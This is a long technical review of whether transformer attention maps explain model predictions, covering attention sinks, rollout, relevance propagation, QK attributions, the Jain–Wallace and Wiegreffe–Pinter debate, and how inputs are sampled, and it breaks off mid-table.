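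Length also ignores direction, so two tokens that contribute 1.2 and −1.2 both look important although they cancel. Like effective attention, the measure is sensitive to anything that all values share, such as the term $b^V$. In the example, adding 1 to every value changes the contributions from 0.2, 0 and 1.2 to 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6.

### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. BERT's separator is an example. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the sequence, but it is sometimes a punctuation mark.

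Most heads in a large language model have an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B have a sink on ordinary text. The figure for LLaMA3-8B is still 91% on random tokens, so the sink has little to do with what the text means. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.8 and found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B. The proportion of sink heads depends heavily on the threshold, so it is hard to interpret if the threshold isn't given.

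Gu and colleagues also found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to tokens with values of 0.05, 1 and 3. The contributions are 0.045, 0.06 and 0.12. The third token contributes most but has the palest cell on a heatmap of the weights, where the first cell is almost black and the other two are almost white.

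A common remedy is to leave out the sink's column and rescale the rest. The remaining weights become 0.6 and 0.4, as if the head were mainly combining two tokens. These weights would give an output of 1.8, but the actual output is 0.225. The rescaled map omits the weight on the sink, which shows that the head is nearly inactive at this position.

### Why sinks form

The most common explanation starts from softmax, which makes the weights in a row add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no token is useful. If one token has a value vector close to zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues describe a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In their example, the marker has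 the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this explanation for an artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model makes almost no error, then with high probability it must put nearly all its attention on the beginning-of-sequence marker at every position without the trigger. If it instead put a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens at those positions, the value matrix would have to shrink their contents to almost nothing, because the contents are random and will not reliably cancel. The matrix cannot do this because it must also pass on those contents when the trigger appears.

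For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer at some position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which produces weights that need not add up to 1. Gu and colleagues had already found that no sinks emerged in trained language models of up to a billion parameters when they replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which does not normalise the weights.

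Barbero and colleagues offer a reason why a model would learn to switch off so many heads. Every layer mixes information between positions, and with enough layers or a long enough input, the vectors at different positions become too similar to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing. They trained small models on the same amount of text but with different input lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token inputs and much more common in models trained on longer inputs, as the explanation predicts.

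They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, and the effect spread much further through the other positions when they removed the beginning-of-sequence marker. This second result is harder to interpret, because a model trained with the marker always in first place was never trained on inputs without it. In their small models trained that way, removing the marker eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models were failing in general.

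Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the first token becomes the sink. Under a causal mask it can attend only to itself, so its vector does not depend on the rest of the text. In the Llama and Qwen models they studied, early feed-forward layers then make a few entries of this vector very large. The model rescales each vector before the next attention layer, which leaves these few entries and shrinks the others to almost nothing. The rescaled vector is nearly the same whatever the first token is, so a head can easily learn queries that match it. More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary produced the very large entries when placed first.

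Sinks can form without the enormous entries. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the design at a time. One change to the rescaling reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 92, but the share of heads with sinks fell only from 46% to 42%. Shrinking each head from 128 entries to 8 reduced the share to 4%, but also made the model worse at predicting text. Gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current vector, removed most of the sinks with little effect on prediction.

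The gating result counts against Barbero and colleagues' view that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. It fits a weaker version of their argument, in which a model needs some way to turn off a head and uses a sink when the architecture provides no other way.

It is less clear whether softmax is the only cause. Ran-Milo notes that Mamba-based models, which lack softmax attention, do not have sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports the opposite for Falcon-Mamba-7B, where the first token receives the largest share and the effect grows with depth. Mamba does not compute attention weights, so the study reconstructs a "hidden attention" matrix and adapts Gu and colleagues' measure to it. The two claims may therefore rest on different definitions of a sink. Ran-Milo's theorem would hold either way, because it shows that softmax requires a sink on a certain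 task, not that other mechanisms cannot produce one.

### Bright patches and register tokens

Attention maps from large vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches, often have bright spots on plain background, such as a stretch of sky. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study's explanation. According to that study, the spots are patches with unusually long vectors, and they appear where the image is repetitive. These vectors hold little information about their own patches but a good deal about the whole image. The study proposed that the model reuses redundant patches as storage. It added register tokens, which are extra tokens with no image content, to store this information instead, and reported that the spots disappeared from the maps and that performance stayed the same or improved.

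If this account is right, the weight behind a bright spot on the sky may matter because the head takes information about the whole image from that position, even though the model doesn't necessarily rely on the sky itself. Removing the spot from the attention map would then hide a real contribution.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons. Editing their activations has a similar effect to adding registers, without retraining. This identifies which part of the network produces the spots, but not why training leads to them.

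Sinks in text models may not always be empty either. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews earlier work on sinks and cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink encodes global information that affects what the model generates. A short value vector is good evidence that a particular head is idle, but the token's position is not.

### A position is not a word

Storage in background patches is an extreme case of the mixing that happens throughout a transformer. From the second layer on, a line between two words connects two mixtures of information from many positions, and a third word may be the reason for the connection.

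*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for examining attention heads, traces a clear example in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. One head often attends between unrelated places in a text. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention at "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", though nothing about the word "a" explains this.

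The researchers found an earlier head that attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit mentioned earlier, and writes Zambia-related features at "a". A feature is a direction in the residual stream that becomes active for a recognisable concept. The later head was responding to the contrast between Ivory Coast and Zambia, and the information about Zambia happened to be stored at "a".

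To test this, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places. With "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. The "a" comes before the replaced words, so under the causal mask its vector stayed the same and only the query changed. Across the other 51 African countries, the median attention to "a" was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head avoids linking a country to itself, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original weight.

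### Attention rollout and attention flow

Several methods try to follow information back to the input tokens. One is attention rollout, the averaging and mixing procedure mentioned earlier, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020. If $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ is the average of the heads in layer $\ell$, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, the formula is:

$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + I\right), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

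Take a two-layer model with one head per layer and three tokens. In the first layer the first token attends to itself, the second divides its attention evenly between the first token and itself, and the third has the familiar weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. In the second layer the third token's weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Mixing with the identity turns the first layer's rows into (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the second layer's last row into (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). Rollout for the third token is then

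$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.4\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.55\,(0.1, 0.2, 0.7) = (0.205,\ 0.41,\ 0.385).$$

The second layer's map alone gives the first token a share of 0.1. Rollout raises this to about 0.2 because it also counts the first layer, where half of what the second position received came from the first token.

The result depends heavily on the fixed half share for the residual stream. Without it, the product of the two attention matrices would give 0.52, 0.44 and 0.04, and the first token would rank highest instead of lowest. Rollout also ignores value vectors. If the second token's value in the first layer is 0, as in the original example, 0.21 of its 0.41 rollout score comes through attention links that contributed nothing.

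Sinks make this worse because any share that reaches the first token stays there. If every later position in all 12 layers of GPT-2 small gave the first token 57% of its attention, the average Vig and Belinkov measured, rollout would assign the first token 98% of the total, even if that token's value vectors were close to zero.

Barbero and colleagues' work on mixing gives rollout some mathematical support. They prove an upper limit on how strongly a small change to one input token can affect the final vector at another position. For each path between the two positions, they multiply the attention weights along it. The limit is the sum of these products times a constant raised to the power of the number of layers. Rollout adds up similar products. But the influence can be small even when the limit is high. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any influence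 a token has by changing where later heads attend.

Attention flow, from the same 2020 work by Abnar and Zuidema, treats the mixed weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the position of interest. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, 0.05 can flow from the first token through the first position, 0.25 through the second and 0.1 through the third, for a total of 0.4.

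| Measure for the third token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer weights | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Product of weights, no residual stream | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.205 | 0.41 | 0.385 |
| Flow | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Flow avoids the repeated multiplication that makes long paths look negligible. It calculates each token's maximum separately, so its totals are not shares of a whole. It also treats an attention weight as a limit on how much information can pass, which is doubtful. The weight scales a vector, and a vector multiplied by 0.1 can still carry all its information if later layers are sensitive to it.

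### Relevance propagation

Rollout and flow give the same map whichever answer the researcher wants to explain. A method that Hila Chefer and colleagues published in 2021 starts from one chosen output, such as the score for "cat" in an image classifier, and works backwards through the layers. Fixed rules divide the score among the parts of each layer, including the feed-forward layers, and each attention weight's share is called its relevance. The method multiplies the relevance by the gradient of the chosen score with respect to the weight, which measures how much the score would change if the weight changed slightly. It then sets negative results to zero, averages over the heads, adds the identity matrix and multiplies the layers' matrices together as rollout does.

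The gradient depends on the value vectors, which attention weights leave out. In the three-token example, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the corresponding value, 1, 0 or 3, so the link to the second token disappears. A sink with a value near zero would fade for the same reason. The method can also produce separate maps for "cat" and "dog" from the same image.

The relevances still depend on the rule chosen for dividing the score. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can mislead about what would happen if a token were missing. Setting negative results to zero also hides tokens that counted against the chosen answer. If a film review contains both "dull" and "brilliant", a map for the positive score may leave out "dull".

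### QK attributions

All three methods take the attention weights as given and do not explain why a head attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a study from Anthropic, address that question with QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to express each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few features. Suppose the vector at the attending position is a sum of features $f_m$ with strengths $c_m$, and the vector at the other position is a sum of features $g_n$ with strengths $d_n$. Apart from the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score is then

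$$s = \sum_m \sum_n c_m d_n \, f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{terms for the bias and the error},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a researcher can list the pairs by size. This is how Luger and colleagues explained the attention from "Ivory" to "a": the largest term paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian one.

The method can separate heads that look alike on a map. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads connect the colour to "banana" in the two cases. Pairing yellow with banana raises the score in one group of heads and lowers it in the other, while pairing red with banana does the reverse. When the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one in the queries of these heads, the answer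 changed from "Yes" to "No". This result gives the explanation causal support, which the list of feature pairs could not provide by itself.

QK attributions explain scores, while an attention map shows weights. Softmax makes each weight depend on all the scores in its row. In the three-token example, the scores are 0, 0.69 and 0.69. If the third score fell to 0, the second token's weight would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, although none of its own feature pairs had changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand. The method also assumes that the features capture what the head uses. Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct goes into the error term, and in one multiple-choice question, the researchers couldn't trace how the model had identified the correct answer because of such errors.

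Even a full explanation of one head's scores may cover only part of a computation. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained replacement models to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. When each learned feature could use only one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. The results, which they describe as preliminary, suggest that models often spread a single operation over several heads, so that one head's map shows only part of the operation.

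## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

An attention map omits the value vectors, and in later layers each column refers to a mixture of many words. The map could still show which words a prediction depends on if these limitations matter little in practice. Researchers have tested this by changing attention weights or deleting words and measuring how the output changes. The best-known tests come from a dispute in 2019 and used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Tests on current language models have given mixed results.

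### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the model's output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) takes this definition of plausibility from Jacovi and Goldberg. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as negative only because the review is long, while a heatmap highlights "waste of time". The heatmap is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that cited the length would be faithful, but few readers would find it convincing. As Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, as long as it gives the real reason for the mistake.

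Naim and Asher define the causal part more precisely. A feature of the input faithfully explains a prediction if the input has that feature and the model would have predicted something else without it. Researchers usually check this in two ways. In a comprehensiveness test, they remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. In a sufficiency test, they keep only those words and see whether the output stays the same.

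Redundancy can make a comprehensiveness test misleading. If a review contains two damning sentences and either is enough for a negative rating, removing one doesn't change the rating, even though both supported it. Naim and Asher think this may be harmless in text classification, where one input often contains several sufficient clues. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against an explanation than it first appears.

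### Jain and Wallace's argument

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights are faithful explanations. Their argument has four premises:

1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word mattered.
2. In trained models, they agree only weakly.
3. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction.
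4. In trained models, they often do not.

Premises 1 and 2 would be enough to conclude that attention weights are not faithful explanations, and so would premises 3 and 4.

Most of their models were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector for each position. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one row of weights rather than a separate map for every head. For comparison, they trained simpler models that transform each word separately before averaging. The tasks included seven two-way classifications (of film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge summaries), question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

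Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others, one based on the gradient of the output with respect to each word and one based on the change in output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews from IMDb, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agreed on a little over two thirds of word pairs, where chance would give half. Across all tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

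Agreement was much higher in the simpler models, from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of this follows from arithmetic, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. In a model that doesn't mix information between words, the gradient for a word then contains that word's attention weight as a factor. In a BiLSTM, as in the later layers of a transformer, every position's vector can depend on the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing explains the weak agreement in the BiLSTM.

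They first tested premise 4 by randomly shuffling the attention weights across positions in each text 100 times and recording the median change in the output. In one negative review, the model's attention was concentrated on the word "waste", yet shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that do not overlap at all. For scale, the two rows of weights that both gave 1.4 in the three-token example have a divergence of 0.21. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. In the negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output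 at 0.01.

The tolerance of 0.01 is less strict than it looks for a confident prediction, because an output of 0.02 instead of 0.01 would pass even though it doubles the odds of a positive review. The discharge summaries were a more informative exception, because when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually did change the prediction. This is probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

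### Erasing highly weighted items

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance. These inputs are already mixtures of words, so the earlier layers alone cannot explain a failure to rank them correctly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again. Zeroing and rescaling the weights has the same effect as masking the corresponding tokens before the softmax.

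They trained six classifier designs on each of four datasets, for 24 classifiers in total. One dataset contains questions sorted into ten topics, and the other three contain IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted by rating. The test sets ranged from 13,548 to 650,000 texts. In the design they discuss most, the final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences.

Erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and in most exceptions the two effects were nearly equal. But on each dataset, neither erasure changed the decision in at least 84% of test texts. Depending on the dataset, only erasing the top sentence changed the decision in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, and only erasing the random one did in under 3%. Serrano and Smith were surprised that the decision changed so rarely, because most texts had few sentences, although they note that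 a text about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

To deal with redundancy, they erased items one after another until the decision changed, starting with the highest attention weight, and then repeated this with other rankings. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often took fewer erasures than ranking by attention. In every model that mixed information between words, the texts where the gradient ranking took fewer erasures outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often took fewer still. In the three-token example, this product is each token's contribution to the output. Both of these rankings include information about the vectors, which the attention ranking leaves out.

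The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because they measure the sensitivity of the same decision that the test tries to change. Even so, attention often failed to find the smallest set of items the decision depended on. In the models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. They did not test models with several heads or with self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to one another, so their figures do not apply directly to transformers.

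### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the evidence for premise 2 and concentrate on premises 3 and 4. They object that Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights separately for each text, as if the weights could be set freely. In a trained model, one component computes the weights for every text, and the other layers have learned to work with it. A set of alternatives that no single model would produce is weak evidence about real models. Bhardwaj and colleagues later raised a similar objection to the proof that different weights can produce the same output.

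Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject premise 3 for some purposes. They argue that attention offers one explanation of a prediction, which is not false just because another exists. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces their 179 weights to a single number, so alternative explanations are unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that someone who wants the one faithful account of how a model connects input and output can reasonably require an explanation to be unique.

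Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on BiLSTMs like Jain and Wallace's. In the first, they trained models whose attention was fixed at equal weights for all words. On two news datasets, these models scored within 0.01 of the normal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a prediction on these datasets stays the same when the weights change, that shows only that the task does not need attention, so it cannot support premise 4 as a claim about models that rely on attention.

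The second test retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably, so finding very different adversarial weights for those patients is less remarkable than it seems.

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete second model, to match the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This is much harder than changing the weights for one text, but it often worked. On IMDb, one adversary kept an F1 score of 0.905 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) while its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the limit of 0.69. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 for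 an adversary with a similar difference. A copy trained only to match predictions ended up with weights close to the original's, with differences between 0.04 and 0.10. These results support a weaker form of Premise 4. Single models with very different attention exist for some tasks, but training did not produce them unless it also rewarded different weights.

In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether such alternatives are equally good explanations. They froze the attention weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simple network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. They compared these weights with equal weights, weights that the simple network learned itself and weights from an adversary.

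| F1 score of the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat the simple network's own weights on every dataset, so they contain information about which words are useful for the task. The adversary's weights did badly except on the anaemia task, where they were also closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversary's weights are not an equally good explanation.

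Attention weights can be faithful to one model without being useful to another. An adversary's BiLSTM can move the information from "waste" to the position of "was" and then attend to "was". Its weights would reflect what that model does, but they would be useless to a network that receives only the word "was" at that position. The diagnostic therefore shows that the original weights are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they identify what caused the original model's predictions.

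### What the 2019 tests left open

No one in the dispute had an independent measure of what caused a prediction. Premise 1 relies on gradients and deletion as a standard, but Jain and Wallace themselves say that neither is ground truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more practical objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers would use attention to measure importance when saliency methods already score the input words directly. A good answer would need to show that attention adds something to these methods, such as where a head takes its information from.

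Naim and Asher later reported that original and adversarial weights with the same predictions also have the same efficient attention, up to rounding. Efficient attention is their own modified version of the weights. It is not clear why this should hold in general. When the value vectors are the same, equal efficient attention implies equal output from the attention layer. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's training required only similar predictions, and many different outputs can lead to the same prediction.

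Naim and Asher also argue that attention must have explanatory value because a transformer without it would perform no better than its feed-forward layers. This is a good reason to think the attention mechanism matters to the output, but it does not show that the size of one weight measures the importance of one word.

### Shifting attention in language models

The 2019 tests changed attention in classifiers with a single attention layer. In a July 2026 preprint, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tried something similar in models that generate text. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help carry context forward. If so, more attention to these tokens might help the model use earlier text.

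Adding 2, the largest constant tested, to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads, raised attention by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, measured five tokens back.

| Model | Runs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 seeds, 100 samples | None significant; best +0.33 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 seeds, 50 samples | +2.82 points at 15 tokens, −1.53 at 40; about zero overall |
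| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 seeds | None |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 seeds | Harmful; worst −5.03 points at 10 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes the model's processing but does not drive it. Their experiment supports this less firmly than the table suggests. They checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens and acknowledge that attention may not have shifted at 40 to 90 tokens, where the lack of an effect matters most. They also describe the result for the largest model as preliminary because it comes from two seeds. That model's worst result came with a constant of only 0.1, which changes the ratio between two weights by about 11%.

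The reported rise of 16% to 24% is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the ratio between that token's weight and any unchanged token's weight by about 7.4. If the other scores in a head stay the same, a rise this small means that function tokens already held around four fifths of the head's attention. The starting values, 0.0113 and 0.0112, are also almost the same as the averages for all tokens at that distance, 0.0113 and 0.0110, so the reported rise may describe tokens in general rather than function tokens.

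Dangal and Shakya do not say what the percentage points measure either. They define "degradation" as the decline of attention with distance but also use the word for predictions. If the points refer to attention, the experiment did not measure behaviour.

In a separate test, Dangal and Shakya gave the models four made-up facts and checked whether each model ranked the right name above three distractors, with 200 trials at each distance. At 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5%. Attention falls faster with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its lower score is what one would expect if attention helped retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya consider the result the opposite of what one would predict from attention. Better evidence for their view is that both models improved with distance (from about 36% at 10 tokens) while average attention fell. However, the longer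 distances also put more space between the facts, which may have made the task easier.

### Attention as a ranking of input words

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared attention more directly with other measures of importance. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification and two text-generation datasets. For attention, they used the raw weights in the last layer.

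Huang and Chan's tests blank out words at random, with probabilities that depend on each word's importance score, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. An earlier version of the test favored scoring methods with higher average scores, because they kept more words. On IMDb reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and random scores beat attention on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.052. Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words, and average the results over shares from 5% to 95%.

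With this correction, attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both models, by 0.493 to 0.427 in the first and 0.461 to 0.365 in the second. It was about level with four gradient-based methods, whose averages ranged from 0.500 to 0.505 in the first model and from 0.458 to 0.467 in the second. This is evidence that attention can indicate which words are important. But the advantage over random scores appeared mainly when the model kept more than half of the words, so it does not show that a few dark cells can account for an output.

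Attention did about as well as random scores on comprehensiveness (0.768 against 0.779 in one model, 0.507 against 0.499 in the other). The poor result in the first model comes from one dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Attention got 1.574 on BoolQ and random scores got 1.888, while results on the other datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, the first model's averages are 0.567 for attention and 0.502 for random scores. In the second model, leaving out BoolQ puts attention slightly behind (0.516 against 0.523). Whether attention beats random scores on this test therefore depends on the model and the task. The test also replaces word vectors with zeros, which may make a model behave differently than it would on ordinary text.

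### One map and an average over many

The erasure tests suggest that if one item in a single map has far more weight than another, erasing it will probably change the output more. But the difference in weight is a poor guide to the difference in effect, since Serrano and Smith found many pairs of items whose weights differed by 0.4 but whose effects were almost equal. Agreement with gradients also varies between texts. On the SST sentences, Jain and Wallace's τ averaged about 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so for one sentence it could easily be 0.2 or 0.6, and a reader can't tell which from the map.

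A researcher who cares about one input can test that input directly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation of the prediction, and tests this by removing the sentences with the highest weights and checking whether the predictions change. Such a test is good evidence about that case, particularly if the researcher also removes several sentences together, since some may repeat the same information.

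Averaging many attention maps reduces noise but can also hide differences in individual heads. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. When the model was likely to use the word by default, attention to the forbidden word, averaged over all heads and layers, was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. Average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. In a model with 1,000 heads, if a single head raised its attention to "Do not" from 0.1 to 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.0004, too little to show at three decimal places. The average therefore does not separate success from failure, but one or a few heads still could.

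Averages over inputs can hide differences in the same way. In Jain and Wallace's diabetes task, changing the weights mattered mostly for patients with the disease, but 1,295 of the 1,614 test cases were patients without it. An average over the whole test set would mainly describe the patients for whom changing the weights mattered less.

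## Which inputs the examples come from

The diabetes result depended on which patients the test set contained. The same problem arises when a researcher picks inputs for an attention map. A general claim about a head covers a whole set of inputs, called the population. If the claim is that a head links pronouns to the nouns they stand for, the population could be every pronoun in English text or only those in film reviews. The head might do this reliably in one population and rarely in the other.

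The broadest population researchers usually have in mind for a language model is text like its training data. They also have to decide what to count. A head computes a row of weights for every token, so "80% of cases" could mean 80% of texts, 80% of attending tokens, or 80% of the tokens where the head attends strongly to something other than an attention sink.

### Four ways of choosing inputs

Researchers can write prompts by hand, use a dataset built around one task, sample varied text at random, or select the passages from a large collection that an attention head responds to most strongly. Each choice can lead to a different description of the same head.

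Suppose a head processes a million tokens of ordinary text. At 100 closing brackets it gives the opening bracket a weight of 0.95, and at 2,000 surnames it gives the first name a weight of 0.6. Everywhere else it attends to the first token of the text.

| Inputs | What the researcher would probably see |
|---|---|
| Ten sentences she wrote to test how the head handles names | Surnames attending to first names |
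| A dataset of short questions about people | Mostly surnames attending to first names |
| The ten tokens with the highest weights, ignoring the first token | Only brackets |
| 200 tokens drawn at random | Only attention to the first token |

Hand-written prompts usually start from a hypothesis, so they contain the pattern the researcher is looking for and little else. They can show that a head is able to do something, but not how often it does so. Artificial prompts are also often ungrammatical, so a researcher may mistake a response to something incidental, such as repetition, for a response to a concept. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes this risk for neurons.

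A task dataset contains many inputs of one kind. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Ameisen and Batson studied successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday". They collected numbers, letters, days and months, and found a head whose OV circuit maps about 80% of these items to their successors. They then removed heads one at a time while the model processed sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5", and this head was among the five that mattered most. This is good evidence about ordered sequences, but the researchers leave open whether the heads also help with numbered lists, years or ordinary prose, where such sequences are much less common.

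Top-activating examples come from real text, but they show only the extreme end of the head's responses. "Top" also needs a definition, because a head produces a row of attention weights and an output vector for each token. HeadVis, Anthropic's tool for examining attention heads, ranks texts by their largest attention weight. Luger and colleagues specify in its code notes that this maximum excludes the first token's row and column. Under a causal mask the first token always gives itself a weight of 1, so without this rule every text would tie. Ranking by the length of the head's output vector would also reflect the value vectors and could produce a different list.

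Random samples show behaviours in proportion to how common they are, so they are well suited to estimating how often a head does something. But they often miss rare behaviours. In the invented example, about two-thirds of random 200-token samples would contain neither brackets nor surnames of the relevant kind. A researcher could instead sample at random from the tokens where the head gives more than half its attention to something other than the first token. About 95% of these would be surnames, although the top ten examples contain none.

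### An interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that top-activating examples can look consistent and still be misleading. They studied individual neurons and directions in BERT's final layer, not attention maps. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and recorded the vector at the classification token, counting each of its 768 entries as one neuron. They looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave a neuron its highest values.

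For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described a historical event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have reached a clear, apparently well-supported interpretation that the other two would have contradicted.

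To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
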